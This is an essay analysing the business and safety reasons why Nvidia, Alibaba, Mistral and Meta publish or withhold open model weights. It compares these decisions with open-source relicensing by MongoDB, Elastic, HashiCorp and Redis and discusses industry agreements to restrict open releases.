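Nvidia also learns about chips by training models. While working on Nemotron, it found a way to train with only four bits per weight, which uses much less energy and is influencing the design of its future systems. Nvidia would still get this benefit even if other companies' free models were better.

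In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised that the site would stay open to every model builder and that nobody would need Nvidia's hardware to use it. Commenters quoted by The Indian Express replied that Nvidia could still make the site's models run fastest on its own chips. The US Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a basic distribution point for AI, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. Nvidia gives up little by keeping Huang's promise while it sells most of the chips anyway. Keeping it while a rival chip maker was winning customers through the site would be better evidence of principle.

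### Alibaba and its cloud

Alibaba sells computing and access to its models through its cloud business. In December 2026 it was giving away small models but keeping its newest flagship closed. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) reports that the company published Qwen4-35B-A3B on 4 December under Apache 2.0, a licence that lets anyone modify the model and use it commercially. Less than three weeks earlier, Alibaba had launched the far larger Qwen4-Max only as a hosted service, according to Stan's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (2026).

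Alibaba had made the weights of its previous flagship, Qwen3.8-Max, from the summer of 2026, public. The Decoder's report on the launch says it was the first Max-class model the company had opened in this way. But its licence was more restrictive than that of a smaller model in the series, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*. The model card from Qwen, Alibaba's model team, also lists features that only the hosted version had, such as image input and the option to turn off extended reasoning. Software companies had long worked in a similar way. Casadesus-Masanell and Llanes (2009) use the term "mixed source" for companies that publish an open version of a program and earn their money from proprietary code that complements it.

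Closing Qwen4-Max makes commercial sense because developers who want it have to go through Alibaba, whereas other cloud companies can run a published model and, if its licence allows, sell access to it. Alibaba charges $1.50 per million tokens (word fragments) sent to Qwen4-Max and $4.50 per million that the model produces. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* lists the earlier model's prices as $2 and $6. The price cut looks more like an attempt to win users for Alibaba's cloud than to earn more from each one.

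Safety may also have played a part in Alibaba's decision to keep its model closed. The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* reports that Alibaba strengthened the model's security after several incidents raised concern about cyber risks from open-weight models. But the same article says Moonshot made similar changes, and Moonshot still published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Safety concerns alone don't explain Alibaba's decision.

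Cloud sales don't directly explain the small models either. Alibaba says people can run Qwen3.8-27B on consumer hardware, and even on a laptop if they compress it, so they don't need to rent computing power. These models probably work more like free samples, since a programmer who starts with a small Qwen model may later pay for the large one.

Alibaba may release the weights of a flagship model again as it develops more products to sell alongside its models. It owns a chip designer, T-Head, and aims to build 20 gigawatts of data centre capacity by 2032. If customers would rent that capacity or buy T-Head's chips to run a free flagship, Alibaba would gain more from releasing one.

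### Mistral and its contracts

Mistral sells hosted access to its models, and it installs and adapts them under contract for companies and public bodies. It published its first model, Mistral 7B, under Apache 2.0 in September 2023. In February 2024 it offered the stronger Mistral Large only as a paid service. That July it published the weights of Mistral Large 2, but businesses had to buy a licence to run it themselves for commercial purposes.

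A bank that wants to keep its data on its own machines can try a free model before it pays Mistral to adapt a better one. Mistral's expertise complements the free model, much as consulting did for IBM. But the bank's own engineers or a larger consulting firm could do the work instead, and Mistral would then earn nothing from its free model. Mistral dealt with this in the case of Mistral Large 2 by releasing the weights but reserving commercial use in the licence. Such a licence works best against large businesses, the customers Mistral most wants to charge, because they are easy to sue.

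### When giving the model away stops paying

Small changes to the worked example are enough to make the chip company stop publishing.

| What changes | If it gives the model away | Its best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $13m | Sell the model, $11m |
| It could win every customer at $20,000 per licence | $13m | Sell the model, $15m |
| Training costs $10 million instead of $5 million | $8m | Train no model, $9m |
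| Rivals supply the chips for half of the additional projects | $8.5m | Sell the model, $9.5m |
| Another company already gives away an equally good model | $13m | Train no model, $18m |

In the second row, the model has become a product worth selling. Netscape gave away its browser to sell server software, and Spolsky recalls that the company was surprised when the telecoms company MCI offered it a lot of money for the browser. A company that trains a much better model than it expected may be similarly surprised to find that customers will pay for it.

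A company's profit on the products its free models help sell may not grow as fast as the cost of training its next model. The company can respond by publishing only smaller models, which cost less to train. To outsiders, this would look much like withholding its best model for safety reasons.

The fourth row describes the risk for a cloud company whose rivals host its free model. The risk is smaller for Nvidia, which can sell chips to all the hosts.

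The last row shows why a company might stop releasing free models even though they still help its business. As long as someone else provides them, it gets the extra chip sales without paying for training. Stopping therefore doesn't mean it would accept an agreement to withdraw free models, since it would lose $9 million in chip profits if the other company's model disappeared and nobody replaced it.

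The tactic can also end when the company stops selling the complement. Netscape's server business did poorly, and AOL dropped it after buying Netscape. The free browser releases continued, and Spolsky thought AOL had a new commercial reason to support them, since people used browsers to reach its entertainment.

### What sellers of chips and models want from an agreement

Suppose that, in the worked example, a university publishes a free model and later joins a coordination agreement under which it stops. The number of projects falls from 600 to 300, and the chip company's profit falls from $18 million to $9 million. The company that sells a closed model goes from no customers to 300 and earns $9 million in licence income. Even if it ran its service at no cost and gave all this income to the chip company, it would only just cover the chip company's loss and have nothing left to pay the university.

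The chip company can also defeat the agreement by training its own free model for $5 million. It would then make $13 million instead of $9 million, recovering a little under half of the lost profit. An agreement that leaves out the sellers of complements may worsen the holdout problem, because one of them may replace the model that the agreement removed. Nvidia is well placed to do this, since it already trains open models and is in talks to buy Reflection AI, another open-model developer, or invest more in it.

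A chip seller such as Nvidia has less reason to oppose a limit that moves customers from open models to closed ones, because it sells chips for both. According to Reporter.gr, Nvidia agreed in 2026 to support an OpenAI data centre project in Ohio and announced plans to guarantee part of the financing for data centres worth up to $500 billion. It would lose more if the closed laboratories ran their services on their own chips, and most if people used AI less. Nvidia could therefore accept an agreement to withhold a few dangerous models more easily than a general slowdown.

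Alibaba would give up little now by promising to withhold the weights of its flagship, Qwen4-Max, because the model is already closed. It might gain a lot if Moonshot made the same promise. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, one of the coding tests for which Alibaba published results, Qwen4-Max scored 48.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 scored 67.2. Alibaba is charging for its model while Moonshot gives away a strong alternative, so it may prefer that Moonshot stop publishing weights over receiving a payment. Mistral would also benefit if Chinese companies stopped publishing weights, as long as the agreement let Mistral continue.

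Many companies that sell complements to open models oppose broad limits on those models. In July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, IBM, Dell and Mistral signed a letter opposing such limits, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia's $12.9 billion Hugging Face bet is about more than AI models*. Dell sells servers, and IBM sells consulting. Mozilla and the Linux Foundation, which have less obvious commercial reasons, signed the same letter. The signatories accepted that open models carry risks and asked for targeted safeguards, so their position is compatible with a narrow capability threshold.

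## Software companies that withdrew their open source licences

Giving a product away to sell hosting works badly when a larger company hosts the same product. Several makers of business software had this problem between 2018 and 2024. Their open source licences let anyone use, modify and resell the code, and many businesses had come to depend on their programs. Cloud providers such as Amazon then sold the programs as ready-made services. *Value Capture Dynamics in Open Source* (Foster and Germonprez, 2026) explains that a cloud provider can profit from a program without owning it, because it earns its money from hosting, support and scale. The companies that wrote the programs changed their licences to recover some of that income.

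### Four changes of licence

| Company and product | Date of change | Old licence | New licence | Return to open source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MongoDB, a database | October 2018 | AGPL | SSPL | None by September 2026 |
| Elastic, maker of the search engine Elasticsearch | February 2021 | Apache 2.0 | SSPL or Elastic License | August 2024 |
| HashiCorp, maker of Terraform, which sets up servers automatically | August 2023 | MPL 2.0 | Business Source License | None by September 2026 |
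| Redis, a fast data store | March 2024 | BSD | SSPL or Redis's own licence | May 2025 |

MongoDB's old licence, the AGPL, required anyone who ran a modified version as an online service to publish the modifications. MongoDB (2018) complained that cloud companies could still capture the value of a popular project while giving little back, and noted that it had spent about $300 million on research and development over a decade. It wrote a stricter licence, the SSPL. MongoDB's *Server Side Public License FAQ* states that a company that sells the program as a service must publish the code of the entire service, including its software for monitoring, backup and hosting. The Open Source Initiative, which decides what counts as an open source licence, has not approved the SSPL.

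Few cloud companies would publish that much of their own code. Wise (2018), writing on a mailing list of the Debian software project, thought MongoDB was trying to force Amazon to choose among five options: publish part of its infrastructure, stop offering MongoDB, pay for another licence, keep using an old version, or buy the company. Amazon instead released its own database, DocumentDB, which works with programs written for MongoDB.

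Elastic adopted the SSPL next, offering it as an alternative to its own licence. Shay Banon, who had started Elasticsearch as a private project in 2009, announced the change on 14 January in *Doubling down on open, Part II* (Banon, 2021). He wrote that the new terms would stop cloud companies from selling the software as a service without contributing to it. Elastic expected little disruption, since over 90% of new downloads were already of a version under its own licence. Foster (2024), in *The New Dynamics of Open Source*, cites the announcement's title as an example of "open washing", or presenting restricted software as open.

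On 10 August 2023, HashiCorp changed the licence of Terraform and its other main products (HashiCorp, 2023). Businesses could still use the new versions commercially for free unless they sold a competing product. Each version becomes open source four years after its release, according to BMann Consulting's *Business Source License*. HashiCorp described the large cloud companies as close partners and blamed "other vendors" that sold its work without contributing much. In Runtime's *HashiCorp closes a door*, co-founder Armon Dadgar said of these rivals, "I don't think asking them politely is going to change their behavior".

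Redis promised in 2018 that its core program would always keep the permissive BSD licence. On 20 March 2024, it announced that cloud companies would have to negotiate terms before selling version 7.4 or later (Redis, 2024). Most of Redis's commercial sales went through the largest cloud providers, and it complained that they were turning its investments into a commodity. In Spolsky's terms, Redis had become a cheap complement that helped other companies sell their cloud services.

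All four companies kept publishing their source code but withdrew the right to use it to compete with them. The changes therefore resemble a restrictive licence on a model's weights more than a decision to keep the weights private.

### Why old versions stayed open

A company can change the licence on code if it owns the copyright. Zaitsev (2018) accepted in *Percona Statement on MongoDB Community Server License Change* that MongoDB was within its rights for this reason, although he ran a competing business and objected to the lack of notice. Outside contributors normally keep the copyright on their code, so many companies ask them to sign a contributor agreement, which can give the company the right to release their work under other terms.

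Such rights matter most under a licence like the AGPL, which requires modified versions to carry the same licence. The BSD licence lets anyone put the code into a product with stricter terms, as long as they keep the original notices. Redis began requiring contributor agreements only when it changed its licence.

None of these changes applied to copies that people already had. An open source licence gives each recipient lasting permission to use and share the code, and Redis confirmed that users could keep its older versions indefinitely under the BSD licence. But old software becomes risky to run as people discover security flaws in it. Redis offered critical fixes to its old versions for a limited time, and HashiCorp told competitors they could not use its future fixes.

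### The forks

Users who reject a new licence can copy the last open version and develop it separately, which programmers call forking. Forking is the main way to punish a company for abandoning open source, because the company can lose users and contributors to the copy.

Amazon launched OpenSearch, a fork of Elasticsearch, in April 2021. Only nine people who had worked on Elasticsearch in the year before the licence change later contributed to OpenSearch, and five of them were Amazon employees. Foster examined commits, the individual changes programmers submit, to measure who wrote the code. Amazon's regular contributors wrote 80% of the new lines in the first year and still wrote 63% in the year to September 2024, when Amazon handed the project to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open source projects.

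More than 100 companies and 1,000 individuals backed a manifesto asking HashiCorp to reverse Terraform's licence change. When it did not, a group of companies started OpenTofu under the Linux Foundation. In OpenTofu's first year, 31 people from 11 organisations made at least five commits each, and none of them had contributed to Terraform before. Employees of one company, Spacelift, wrote over half of the new code.

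Redis risked the most by changing its licence, because outsiders did much of its work. In the year before the change, 12 regular contributors from other companies made 54% of the commits and six from Redis made 28%, although the Redis employees wrote more lines of code. In the six months afterwards, no outsider made five or more commits. Eight days after the announcement, former contributors launched Valkey, also under the Linux Foundation, with public support from their employers. Within six months Valkey had 29 regular contributors, 18 of whom had worked on Redis. They came from ten companies, including Amazon, Google, Huawei and Ericsson.

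Forks on this scale are unusual. Foster counted about 18 projects that companies had moved to restrictive licences since 2018, but found lasting forks of only five, all owned by Elastic, HashiCorp or Redis. Voss argues that a fork succeeds when users can switch to it easily. Programs written for Redis can connect to Valkey without changes, for example, and OpenTofu reads the same files as Terraform.

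### Effects on contributors and revenue

Most companies lost few contributors, largely because they had few from outside the company. Elastic's employees wrote about 95% of the new code in Elasticsearch both before and after the licence change, and HashiCorp's share of Terraform was similarly high. *Before and After the Switch* (Lumbard, Mohammad Afzali and Link, 2026) compares the year before relicensing with the year after in four projects, including MongoDB and Terraform. It found no mass departure of outside core contributors, but activity was flat or slightly lower, and it suggests that relicensing may stall a community's growth. The sample did not include Redis, the clearest case of contributors leaving. Foster had no data on how many users moved to the forks.

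It is unclear whether relicensing makes money. RedMonk's *Software Licensing Changes and Their Impact on Financial Outcomes* (2024) examined MongoDB, Elastic, HashiCorp and Confluent, which had all restricted their licences. Revenue kept growing after the changes, but not noticeably faster than before. MongoDB's market value rose greatly, Elastic's rose moderately and HashiCorp's fell. Revenue growth might have slowed without the changes, so these results don't show that they failed. RedMonk also acknowledges that its sample is tiny and that MongoDB, Elastic and HashiCorp are its clients.

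Buoyant did report a large gain, but from a different kind of restriction. In February 2024 it stopped giving away ready-to-run stable versions of its networking software, Linkerd, while leaving the source code open. Eight months later, according to Foster and Germonprez, it announced that its recurring revenue had doubled and it had become profitable. It used some of the money to hire more people for the open project. This is the company's own account of a single case, but it suggests that some businesses will pay for convenience even when the code is free.

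### Why Elastic and Redis came back

Elastic added the AGPL as a third licence option in August 2024, three and a half years after abandoning open source. Banon denied that the original change had been a mistake, writing that it had been painful but "it worked", because Amazon was now fully invested in its own fork and customers no longer confused the two companies' products. Elastic had earlier welcomed Amazon's decision to rename its service because it would reduce the confusion. Banon's explanation did not entirely convince the programmer Simon Willison (2024), and a company has an interest in describing a reversal as part of a plan.

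Redis returned to an open source licence after 13 months and was more candid about the harm done by leaving. Trollope (2025), in *Redis is now available under the AGPLv3 open source license*, wrote that the restriction had achieved its goal, since Amazon and Google now maintained their own fork, but had hurt the company's relationship with its community. Redis's creator, Salvatore Sanfilippo, had also rejoined the company in November 2024 and wanted his new code to be open source. Willison (2025) quotes him as saying that he couldn't take credit for the decision but hoped he had contributed a little.

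Elastic and Redis both returned to open source under the AGPL, which MongoDB had found too weak in 2018, rather than under their original permissive licences. The forks helped make this possible, because once Amazon had its own version to sell, the two companies had less to fear from letting it use theirs. But the forks don't fully explain the returns, since HashiCorp's rivals also had a fork and HashiCorp did not return. The loss of outside contributors may explain why Redis returned sooner than Elastic, though two cases are too few to settle that.

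### Why users of AI models have less power

AI developers face the same conflict with cloud companies that host their published models. A Redis representative made this comparison in ITPro's *Redis insists license changes were the “only way to compete”*, describing the licence of Meta's Llama models as open source unless you are a company like Google or Amazon. Meta's 2026 licence also has a revenue-based clause.

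A restrictive licence is often enough to deal with a competing cloud company, so a developer that keeps its weights private probably has another reason. It may want income from customers who would otherwise run the model themselves, want to hide technical advances from rivals, or fear misuse by people who ignore licences.

An AI developer also meets less resistance when it closes its models. It trains the weights itself, so it seldom needs outside contributors' permission to change the terms of its next model. Outsiders do useful research on open models, as Habibi found after the release of LLaMA, but they don't write most of the product as they did at Redis. In this respect it is more like Elastic or HashiCorp, which lost few contributors.

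Old weights remain available, just as old code does, and a business that uses a model to sort invoices can keep using it for years. But keeping a fork level with the original developer's work is much harder. A programmer at Ericsson can spend a week improving Valkey, and the project benefits whether or not anyone else contributes. People can improve an old model cheaply by training it further on a particular task, but matching the next generation usually takes a large new training run. That requires a big budget in one place, and small contributions are difficult to combine.

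A fork of a model would therefore be more like OpenSearch than Valkey, because it would need one rich company whose other business depends on the product. Nvidia could support a model as Amazon supported OpenSearch. Most users could not, so their main leverage over a developer is the threat of switching to another developer's open model. Switching is fairly easy because most language models take in text and return text, though a business may have to rewrite its prompts and repeat its tests.

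A coordination agreement would weaken users' threat to leave. If one developer stops releasing open weights, its users can switch to another's models, but if all the leading open developers stop together, users can only keep their old models or pay for a closed service. This would make the agreement more durable than a similar one among software companies, whose users could fork the last open versions. Users would also be less able to resist if the developers used safety as an excuse to raise prices.

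### When to expect a company to close or reopen

The software companies withdrew their open source licences after their products had become popular and a competitor was earning money from them. In a passage quoted by Foster, the software researcher Dirk Riehle explains that a company with a mature product needs the goodwill of open source less, while its investors press harder for profit. An AI developer is therefore most likely to close its models once it has won its users and other companies have started to take the hosting income. This can happen quickly, as when Mistral kept a stronger model closed only five months after publishing its first.

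A long record of openness is weak evidence that a company will stay open. HashiCorp had published open source software for more than a decade, and its founders had cited their belief in freely available code, before it withdrew its open source licence. Redis broke an explicit promise. Legal arrangements keep software open more reliably than promises do. Foster thinks the new forks are unlikely to change their licences, because no single company controls them. But a foundation that owned a model's weights could keep only that model open, because the developer could still train the next one privately.

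A company is most likely to return to an open source licence when its competitor no longer depends on the product, or when it misses the outside help it lost. An AI developer might publish its weights again if cloud companies had good models of their own to sell, or if it fell behind and needed users. The software cases suggest it would choose stricter terms than before.

Companies that withdraw an open licence may also accept delayed release as a compromise. HashiCorp's licence opens each version after four years, and Perforce, which owns the server-management tool Puppet, now keeps the public code several releases behind its commercial version. An AI model would be obsolete after four years, since open models trail closed ones by only months, but one released after six months or a year would still be useful. A developer that already plans to charge for its newest model would give up little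 by promising to publish it later, so other parties to an agreement shouldn't have to concede much in return.

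## Meta's retreat from open weights and partial return

Meta published the weights of its Llama language models from 2023 to 2025. It kept its next flagship closed in April 2026, then published the weights of a version of that model in October. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, explained in 2024 why openness suited the company, so outsiders can check whether Meta changed course when his reasons no longer applied.

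### The business case in the 2024 letter

Zuckerberg's letter *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* came out on 23 July 2024 with Llama 3.1 405B. He devoted much of it to the public good, arguing that open models would spread AI's benefits more widely and be safer because more people could examine them. He also gave three reasons why publishing them was good for Meta's business.

Meta did not want to depend on a competitor's platform. It had built its phone apps under Apple's rules, which Zuckerberg said had blocked some of its products and taxed developers, and he hoped a strong open ecosystem would prevent the same thing from happening with AI. He also expected AI development to stay so competitive that publishing any one model would give away little advantage over the next best. Meta did not rely on selling access to models, so releasing Llama for free would not undercut its revenue as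 it would a closed laboratory's.

The last premise was a slight simplification even then. A filing in a copyright case against Meta showed that the company had revenue-sharing agreements with businesses that hosted Llama (Adebayo, 2025, *Meta agreed to share revenue with Llama AI model hosts, filing reveals*). But the premise was broadly true, since this revenue was small compared with Meta's advertising income.

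A company that publishes weights only for these reasons should reconsider once it has its own platform to protect, a lead worth keeping, or customers who pay for its models.

### From Llama 4 to a closed flagship

Llama 4, which Meta released in April 2025, disappointed many users. Meta advertised one of the models, Maverick, with a high score on a public chatbot ranking, but the version that earned the score was tuned for conversation and was not the one people could download. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) describes the reception of the Llama family as "middling" among users and in independent rankings.

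Zuckerberg responded by rebuilding the company's AI group. He hired Alexandr Wang, co-founder of the data company Scale AI, as chief AI officer after a deal reportedly worth $15 billion, and set up Meta Superintelligence Labs. On 30 July 2025 he published a second letter, *Personal Superintelligence*. He wrote that he still wanted to share the benefits of advanced AI as broadly as possible, but that new safety concerns meant Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

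Meta released the new group's first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026 without its weights. People could use it through Meta's assistant, and selected customers could try an API. *Life After Llama*, an analysis of the change, notes that Muse Spark led on some health and multimodal benchmarks but fell short in coding and agentic work, in which a model carries out long tasks by itself.

Meta did not present the closure as permanent. Zuckerberg promised on launch day that the Muse family would include new open models, and Wang said there were "plans to open-source future versions", according to The Decoder. By July, when Meta announced models for making images and videos, some observers doubted that the closure was temporary. Hindustan Times' *Meta unveils Muse media generation models, and signals shift to proprietary AI* predicted that the Muse family would replace Llama and described this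 as a turn towards proprietary AI.

### The partial return

On 10 August 2026 Zuckerberg published a third and much longer text, *The Future is for Everyone*. He wrote that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon", now that its new laboratory was running. On the same day Meta published Muse Glimmer under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. It had trained the model, which has 30 billion weights, largely on Muse Spark's outputs. Business Today's *Meta unveils Muse Glimmer, a lightweight AI model* reports that a compressed version takes up less than 20GB and runs on a Mac or PC with one consumer graphics card.

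Meta also promised to publish a much larger model, Muse Spark 1.2, which it had launched as a closed service five days earlier. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) interpreted this as a promise to publish the model within a few weeks. Meta did not release Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion weights and uses 42 billion of them at a time, until 15 October, according to the broadcaster CNA.

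| Date | Model | Who can get the weights |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Anyone except the very largest companies, which need permission |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Maverick and Scout | The same |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Nobody outside Meta |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Anyone |
| September 2026 | Muse Spark 1.3 | Nobody outside Meta |
| By October 2026 | Muse Wonder | Nobody outside Meta |
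| October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Anyone, but larger companies need an agreement to sell access |

Meta has kept its stronger model, Muse Wonder, proprietary. Wang said Meta generally doesn't publish its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons, but wants to keep offering good open alternatives (TechCentral.ie, citing Bloomberg).

Meta called Muse Spark Open the most capable open-weight model from an American company, but by 3 December Amazon's Ergo held that position in Raschka's comparison.

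### What became of the three premises

Meta now sells access to its models. ApXML's *Muse Spark 1.3* lists a price of $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens, slightly less than Alibaba charges for Qwen4-Max. Since September, Meta has also offered a personal agent called Muse, with a free tier and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Wang told Axios that the free tier should be enough for most people and that the subscriptions help cover computing costs.

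These prices suggest that Meta cares at least as much about winning users as about immediate profit. It may also want their data. Vercel's *Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor* describes a much lower price for Muse Spark 1.2 for customers who let Meta have the data they send. Meta gets no comparable data from people who run a downloaded copy on their own machines, so a closed service can be worth more to Meta than the fees it brings in.

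Zuckerberg's view of a temporary lead has also changed. In 2024 he thought that competition was so fast that a developer would lose little by giving its lead away. In the 2026 essay he still said that others copy innovations within months, but concluded that "even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable", because people want to use the best model available. That passage was about American policy towards China, not Meta's own releases, but the same reasoning applies to a company. If a short lead is so valuable to American laboratories as a group, it is probably valuable to each of them.

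Meta's timing is at least consistent with this. If Muse Spark Open is the Muse Spark 1.2 that Meta promised in August, it was exclusive to Meta for 71 days. By the time the weights came out, Meta had been selling version 1.3 for six weeks.

Meta still wants to avoid depending on a rival's platform, but it no longer has to publish its best work to do so, because it can build its products on Muse Wonder without sharing it. Smaller open models may still help by getting Meta's AI onto "hardware the company does not control", such as Macs and PCs, as Patience (2026) argues in *Meta Reopens Its Models*. Muse Glimmer fits this explanation well, since Meta is working with AMD, Arm, Dell, Intel and Nvidia to make it run better on their products.

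### A licence aimed at hosting companies

The terms of Muse Spark Open also reflect Meta's new business. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) contains a clause that Meta had used since Llama 2. The clause required any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out to ask for a licence, which Meta could refuse. This affected a handful of companies, such as Google and Apple.

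Muse Spark Open has a revenue limit instead, according to Financial Express. A business that earned more than $20 million in the previous 12 months, counting its affiliates, must sign a separate agreement with Meta before it offers the model through an API or as a hosted service. Moonshot had put a similar clause with the same figure in its Kimi K3 licence in July. The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence* quotes that clause.

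| | Llama 3.2 | Kimi K3 | Muse Spark Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs an agreement | Companies with over 700 million monthly users | Companies that sell access to models and earn over $20 million a year | Companies that earn over $20 million a year |
| For what | Any use | Any commercial use | Selling access to the model |

Graham and Xu, in *Kimi's Tightrope*, call Moonshot's threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud platform that resells models earns more than that. Almost all of them must exceed Meta's threshold too. A hosting company with $25 million in revenue could sell access to Llama 3.2 without a separate deal with Meta, but it needs one to sell access to Muse Spark Open, even if the model would bring in only a small part of its income. Groq, Together AI and several others offered the model from the start, so they have presumably made such deals. DeepSeek, by contrast,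 lets hosting companies sell access to its models freely.

The new terms are looser in one respect. As Financial Express describes them, Google could apparently run Muse Spark Open internally without permission, which the Llama clause did not allow. Meta used to keep its models away from its largest rivals, and now it collects money from companies that resell them. Elastic and Redis made a similar change, though they started from much more open licences.

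Competition from hosting companies cannot fully explain why Meta kept the original Muse Spark closed, since Meta could have published the weights in April with the clause it used in October.

### How far the safety tests explain the closure

Wang says the reason was fear of misuse. In June 2026 he told Bloomberg that Muse Spark had "triggered some high risk areas in the course of early training", particularly in biology. TelecomLive's *Meta’s highest paid employee Alexandr Wang ‘admits’ the company’s previous AI policy* reports that he thought rival laboratories were running into the same problem.

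There is good evidence that Meta found such risks. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, rates the model as "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards, because Meta's testers could not rule out that a public release would materially help someone cause such harm. The report rates the risks of cyberattacks and loss of control as "moderate or lower".

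Meta then added safeguards until it judged the remaining risk acceptable for use inside its own assistant. It trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and set up systems to detect persistent misuse and monitor suspicious users over time. Publishing the weights would have put the model beyond this monitoring and let users train away the refusals, so if Meta believed its own rating, it had a serious reason not to publish them. It had also adopted written risk thresholds in February 2025, more than a year before it had a closed flagship to justify.

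The same report, however, compares Muse Spark with three unnamed open models on what Meta considers the bottlenecks in carrying out a chemical or biological attack. The strongest open model scored 53 to Muse Spark's 67 on chemical threats and 56 to its 50 on biological threats, and both scored 92 on practical execution. If anyone could already download a model about that capable, publishing Muse Spark would have added less risk than its rating suggests. But these are only a few of Meta's tests, and a developer might reasonably prefer not to release a second such model.

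The October release is harder to reconcile with Wang's explanation. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), from 9 July, again rated the model high-risk before safeguards. One month later, Meta promised to publish the weights of that model's successor. According to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026), the company says that it gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because people can modify an open model, and that the model passed Meta's release criteria.

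Perhaps this training removed dangerous knowledge instead of just teaching the model to refuse. Meta may also have decided that keeping Muse Spark closed would prevent little harm, since anyone could download Kimi K3 from 27 July. Either would be a reasonable safety argument for publishing in October what it had withheld in April. But Meta would also have announced that the model passed if it had wanted an open model for business reasons and lowered its standard to get one. Results showing how well the open version's safeguards survive further training by hostile users would help distinguish these possibilities.

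### Money, weakness and belief

If Meta closed Muse Spark to make money, we would expect it to sell its best model, publish versions it has already surpassed, and stop others from reselling those versions without a commercial agreement. Meta now does all three. The Decoder pointed out in April that Meta's enormous spending on AI would eventually have to start paying for itself. But safety concerns would also lead Meta to hold back its strongest model. Only the licence clause on reselling clearly points to a commercial motive, because having to sign such an agreement would hardly deter attackers.

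Meta's weak competitive position explains its return to open weights better than it explains its retreat. Habibi's comparison of models suggested that a developer that has fallen behind has less to lose by publishing. Graham and Xu recount that Moonshot kept its first Kimi model closed, attracted little interest, and switched to open weights. Fortune (2026) suggests that Meta's return in August may similarly have been an attempt to regain momentum after its models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. But Meta was already behind in April, when it kept Muse Spark's weights closed. Llama 4 may have convinced it that publishing a mediocre model earns little goodwill, or the company may have expected its new laboratory to catch up quickly.

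The August essay also served a political purpose. Zuckerberg asked Washington to relax restrictions on training data and to protect distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. OpenAI and Anthropic had been lobbying for help against large-scale distillation. He argued that American open models could not lead without these changes, an argument a company can make more easily if it publishes open models itself. A European legal benefit probably mattered less. The EU's AI Act relaxes some documentation duties for open-source models, but not for those that pose systemic risks, and a licence that restricts resale may not qualify.

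Zuckerberg may still believe what he writes about wide access. His essay rests on the idea that many people with powerful AI will keep each other in check, and he has made related arguments since 2024. If he believes this, he should accept some loss of profit to spread the technology, and Meta does give most people its assistant for free. But free access to a closed service spreads it almost as well, by his standard, as publishing weights does. His main promise in the essay is to deliver AI to billions of people cheaply, with open models as one means among several. He warns against laboratories that keep powerful models "for themselves", but he may not count a closed model that the public can use for free. He can therefore believe in wide access and keep Muse Wonder closed, so his belief is a poor guide to which weights Meta will publish. The departure of Yann LeCun, Meta's longtime chief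 scientist and a prominent defender of openness, also left fewer people at the company who would insist on the difference between free access and open weights.

The software developer Osmani saw the closure as "a defensible call under real constraints, not an abandonment of principle". He hoped that Meta would publish a slightly weaker model alongside its closed flagship. Meta did so six months later, which somewhat supports his reading. But a purely commercial company with a similar flagship would have found the same compromise attractive.

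The most likely explanation is that safety tests delayed the release, while commercial interests largely decided which model Meta would give away and on what terms. Meta has not yet published a model when doing so clearly cost it a lot, so its record offers little evidence of a principled commitment to open weights, though its handling of Muse Wonder could provide some. If Meta publishes Muse Wonder as soon as it has a better model to sell, without new evidence about its risks, the commercial explanation becomes stronger. If Meta keeps it closed long after it has lost its commercial value, and can show that the model exceeds a stated threshold, safety becomes the better explanation.

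### What other parties could have offered Meta

There is no public sign that anyone offered Meta anything to close Muse Spark or reopen it. Meta's decisions followed its own tests and commercial plans, and competitors' actions. Moonshot was probably the strongest outside influence, since it published Kimi K3 two weeks before Zuckerberg's pledge and had already written the kind of licence clause that Meta adopted.

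Meta evidently didn't need to be paid to withhold its flagship model in April 2026, so a rival that had paid it to do so would have wasted its money. By August, Meta was eager to publish again. An agreement covering only Meta's best model would change nothing now, because Meta already keeps that model, Muse Wonder, closed. The agreement would have to cover models like Muse Spark Open, which Meta publishes some months after it has built something better.

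In his essay, Zuckerberg rejects fixed delays and writes that slowing American releases "even by a month" could endanger the country's lead. He is much more open to outside scrutiny before release, and proposes that laboratories give the government unfinished versions of new models, along with engineers to help fix the weaknesses those versions reveal. On biological risk, he thinks developers should change their strategy if harmful examples begin to appear. He would be hard to persuade on this point, because he asks for evidence of actual harm, which may come too late for weights that are already public.

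The government can also offer Meta things it wants, including looser rules on training data and faster approval of data centres. It could make some of these conditional on independent tests of open models. Rivals have less to offer. A promise by Moonshot to stop publishing its weights might reduce the pressure on Meta to release open models, but Zuckerberg opposes restrictions on foreign open models and wants American ones to beat them.

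### Whether the board can hold Meta to its position

Zuckerberg also wrote that no one, including him, should decide alone how to deploy superintelligence. Meta is therefore giving its independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and to review whether each release meets them. He encouraged other laboratories to do something similar.

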